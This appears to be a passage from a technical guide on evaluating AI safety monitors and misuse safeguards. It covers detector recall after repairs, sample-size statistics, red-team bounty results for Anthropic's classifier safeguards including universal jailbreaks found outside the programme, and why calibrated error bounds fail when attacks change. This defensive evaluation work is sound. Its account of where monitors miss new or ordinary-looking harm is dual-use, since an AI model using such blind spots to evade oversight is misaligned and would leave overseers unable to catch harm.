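|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | .040 | .000 | .706 | .610 | .555 | .564 |
| Llama-3 | .002 | .002 | 1.000 | .785 | .789 | .727 |
| Mistral | .438 | .357 | .324 | .472 | .417 | .095 |
| Vicuna | .011 | .009 | 1.000 | .563 | .559 | .492 |

On Llama-2, recall on the other families fell by about five points, but it fell just as much in the control, so the loss probably came from discarding the old references. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, recall on the other families fell only with the targeted references. On Mistral, the repair made detection worse for the targeted family and nearly eliminated detection for the other families.

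The two perfect scores also warrant caution because the test prompts, though new, had the same form as the added references and so do not meet the requirement in the third step.

When a team tests exploration, the control is a detector retrained on the same number of unflagged exchanges, chosen at random. In the running example, 1,000 such exchanges would almost never include a miss, so the control mostly measures the effect of retraining on 1,000 more harmless cases. If the detector retrained on the targeted reviews does no better than the control, targeting the reviews did not help.

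Each version needs several training runs, because chance can have a large effect. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed only the random selection of reference prompts, MTK's recall with Mistral on the targeted family ranged from 0% to 100%.

### Signs of success for each remedy

| Remedy | Sign of success | Misleading sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic relaxation | Known misses with correct labels produce a non-zero gradient, and recall rises under the hard rule | Recall rises only with the soft gate |
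| Exploration | Reviews find new kinds of miss, then fewer of them for the same effort | Reviews find fewer because they keep returning to the same traffic |
| Less filtered training data | Recall rises on cases the old filter would have removed | Recall rises only on filtered test data |
| New labels for a reward model | Independent raters prefer the new policy's outputs | The policy's reward rises |
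| Adversarial training | Searchers with unfamiliar methods find fewer misses or need longer | The search used in training stops succeeding |

For exploration, a team can estimate the chance that the next miss it finds will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate is f₁/n, where n is the number of misses found so far and f₁ is the number of kinds found exactly once. If random review has found 40 misses and ten kinds have appeared only once, the estimate is 25%. If review later brings the total to 240 misses and only four kinds have appeared once, the estimate falls to 1.7%.

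The result depends on how the team defines a kind of failure. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the method to situations missing from a system's data, treats defining the kinds as a key step. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a language model to group failures that need the same fix, then calculates an upper bound on the chance of an unseen kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often the testers check it. Neither approach can count harm that the reviewers fail to recognise.

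Adversarial training is hard to test when red-teamers rarely succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers a developer who retrains a safeguard soon after each successful attack. It suggests making variations of each attack that red-teamers find and giving these to other red-teamers, to check whether the retraining stops the variations too. This tests how well the developer responds to a known attack, but it provides little evidence about attacks that nobody has found.

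### When fewer misses turn up

The number of misses a team finds depends on how many exist and how good the search is. The count can fall because skilled red-teamers have left, reviewers have become less careful, or attackers have moved to methods the search doesn't cover.

To tell how much of a drop in misses came from the repair and how much from a weaker search, the team can keep the old detector and run the current search on it too. Suppose searchers found 20 misses in the old version in January and eight in the repaired version in June, working the same number of hours. If they also find 20 in the old version in June, the repair has removed 60% of the misses that this search can find. If they find only ten, the search is half as effective as it was in January, and the repair accounts only for the drop from ten to eight. The searchers should not know which version they are attacking.

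This comparison cannot detect weaknesses that the January and June searches share. Planted cases can reveal some of them, but only if the cases differ from what the searchers usually find.

### How many harmful cases a test needs

Suppose a repair has raised recall from 60% to 80%. If the team tests each version on its own set of harmful cases, each set needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

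cases, where p₁ is the old recall, p₂ the new one and p̄ their average. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 is for a power of 80%, meaning that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The numerator is (1.27 + 0.53)², or about 3.25, and dividing by 0.2² gives about 81.

| Change in recall | Harmful cases per version |
|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 81 |
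| 60% to 70% | 356 |
| 60% to 65% | 1,470 |
| 95% to 90% | 434 |

The last row concerns the fifth step of the test. A team with 50 cases of another harm could easily miss a drop in recall on that harm from 95% to 90%. A statistically insignificant drop in a small test is therefore weak evidence that the repair did no damage.

At a prevalence of 0.01%, finding 81 harmful exchanges by random review would take about 810,000 reviews for each version, so most teams will have to use collected or planted cases. Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number needed. If 22% of the cases are caught only by the new version and 2% only by the old one, about 45 shared cases are enough to show the 20-point rise in the detection rate.

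These numbers assume independent cases, but variations of one attack are not independent. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) corrects for this with an effective sample size that discounts similar attacks. For n equally weighted cases with an average similarity of ρ between pairs, its formula becomes n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For example, 81 cases with an average similarity of 0.1 count as 81/9, or nine, independent cases.

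### The red-team counts for Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of Anthropic's safeguards by paying outside red-teamers for successful attacks. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Queries | Vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | Exact 95% interval |
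|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals assume that each count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events that occur independently at a constant rate. The rate fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last, but the two systems' intervals overlap widely.

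A direct comparison uses the 14 vulnerabilities found in those two systems. If both had the same true rate, each vulnerability would have a 198/893, or 22%, chance of belonging to the production system. The chance of at most one doing so is

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15.

The one-sided p-value is therefore about 0.15, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the new system's favour about one time in seven. To have an 80% chance of confirming a reduction of this size, the red-teamers would have had to send more than 800,000 queries to each system.

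There is slightly better evidence that it helps for classifiers to read the prompt and the answer together, as they do in all three newer systems. Those systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and comparing them with the first system gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because grouping systems after seeing the results makes it easier to find a difference. The same calculation gives no sign that the production system is more robust than the cascade before it (p of about 0.5).

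Queries are also far from independent. The production system received about 114 per estimated hour of red-teaming, and many were presumably small variations on the same attack. If the 13 vulnerabilities in the first system came from six independent ideas, the p-value for the main comparison would rise from 0.15 to about 0.5.

The number of queries also depends partly on the detector. The researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the programme for something else. This rule would also have excluded any red-teamer who seldom triggered a refusal.

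Other conditions changed between the tests. The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the middle two protected Claude Opus 4, and the last protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues do not think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Starting with the test of the cascade, they also used four new questions in place of four of the original eight, gave red-teamers practice questions with marking criteria, and stopped deducting queries from a limited credit. They raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions.

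These changes could affect the rate in either direction. Practice questions probably made success easier. Free queries may have encouraged red-teamers to send more queries per idea, which would lower the rate per query. Smaller rewards for partial success may have discouraged them from reporting attacks that answered six or seven questions.

### Discovery times and attacks from outside the programme

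The time needed to find a vulnerability is another measure of robustness, but these times are also hard to compare. In the first system, the four attacks that answered all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find. The single-classifier system had one such attack, which took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the only one in the production system took 30 hours.

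Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time, but the minimum of one observation will usually be longer than the minimum of 13, even if the systems are equally hard to attack. The times for individual attacks are self-reported. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who developed the method for estimating total red-teaming hours in *Constitutional Classifiers*, note that their survey answers may overstate the time people spent.

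Nobody found an attack that got the production system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. At the first system's rate of four such attacks in 695,000 queries, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, with a 32% chance of none.

The bounty programme also found no such attack on the cascade. But expert red-teamers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, which are attacks that work on most questions in a field. The red-teamers needed considerable effort and automated tools. Different people and methods thus revealed a weakness that 569,000 queries had not. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable search of the production system, so its lower count may partly reflect a less powerful search.

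### What calibrated risk bounds assume

Some methods choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical limit on a detector's errors. Most limit false alarms. Bista and colleagues compare each new case with n confirmed harmless ones and calculate

p = (1 + number of harmless cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The detector flags the case if p is at most α, so on average it flags at most a fraction α of harmless cases. This requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new harmless cases is equally likely.

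A limit on false alarms does not limit misses. The summary *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports that the monitor from *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* had a recall of 99.5% on one data set and 32% on another, with the same 20% limit on false alarms. The monitor used scores from a model trained on similar data for the first data set and scores from Llama Guard for the second.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* also shows how to limit misses. If the detector misses k of n₀ confirmed harmful cases at some threshold, that threshold satisfies a limit of ε when

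(k + 1) / (n₀ + 1) ≤ ε.

A limit of 5% therefore requires at least 19 harmful cases, and with exactly 19 the detector must catch them all. With 99, it can miss four. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version holds for nearly all of them but usually needs more cases.

Both versions assume that future harmful cases are exchangeable with the confirmed ones. A team that calibrates on its own alarms violates this assumption badly. In the running example, the detector caught all 60 confirmed harmful exchanges because the team confirmed only exchanges it had flagged. Under the formula, the current threshold would satisfy a miss-rate limit of 1/61, or 1.6%, although the true miss rate is 40%.

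Calibrating on filtered data causes the same problem. In the earlier keyword filter example, the detector misses only 5% of the harmful exchanges that pass the filter but 39% of all harmful exchanges, so a limit based on the filtered cases would be far too low.

Bista and colleagues give a limit that allows for changed data. Their limit is α plus the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest amount by which the probability of any group of cases differs between the two. In the keyword example, the filter removes 40% of harmful exchanges, so for misses the distance is 40 percentage points and a 5% limit becomes 45%, which is correct but not very useful. To calculate this limit, the team would also need to know how common the missing cases are.

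*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which tests safeguards on the tool calls of AI agents, proposes measuring such changes in recorded runs and recalibrating when they become too large. On unfamiliar sets of tools, a fixed threshold stayed within its error limit in 14 of 24 conditions, a single threshold calibrated for a guarantee in 12, and fixed thresholds for separate roles in 19. Measuring changes helps when traffic changes visibly, but there may be almost no change to measure if a new kind of harm looks like ordinary traffic.

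A stricter threshold doesn't make up for changed data either. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold that raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies flagged 7.8% of new harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from another. It also caught fewer harmful replies from the first model, down from 11 of 19 to one.

Some methods can at least withhold a guarantee that the data do not support. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of robot control, sets a limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of early detection, and its method abstains if it cannot certify both. On unfamiliar tasks, the method often met these targets, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applied.

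*Can We Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) points out that work on choosing thresholds usually assumes that live data resemble the training data, although monitors are supposed to protect against unforeseen threats. The assumption can also fail gradually, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work showing that deployed filters missed more attacks as the attacks changed over months. A team therefore has to add newly found misses to its calibration set and repeat the test, and even then the guarantee covers only harm similar to the examples in that set.
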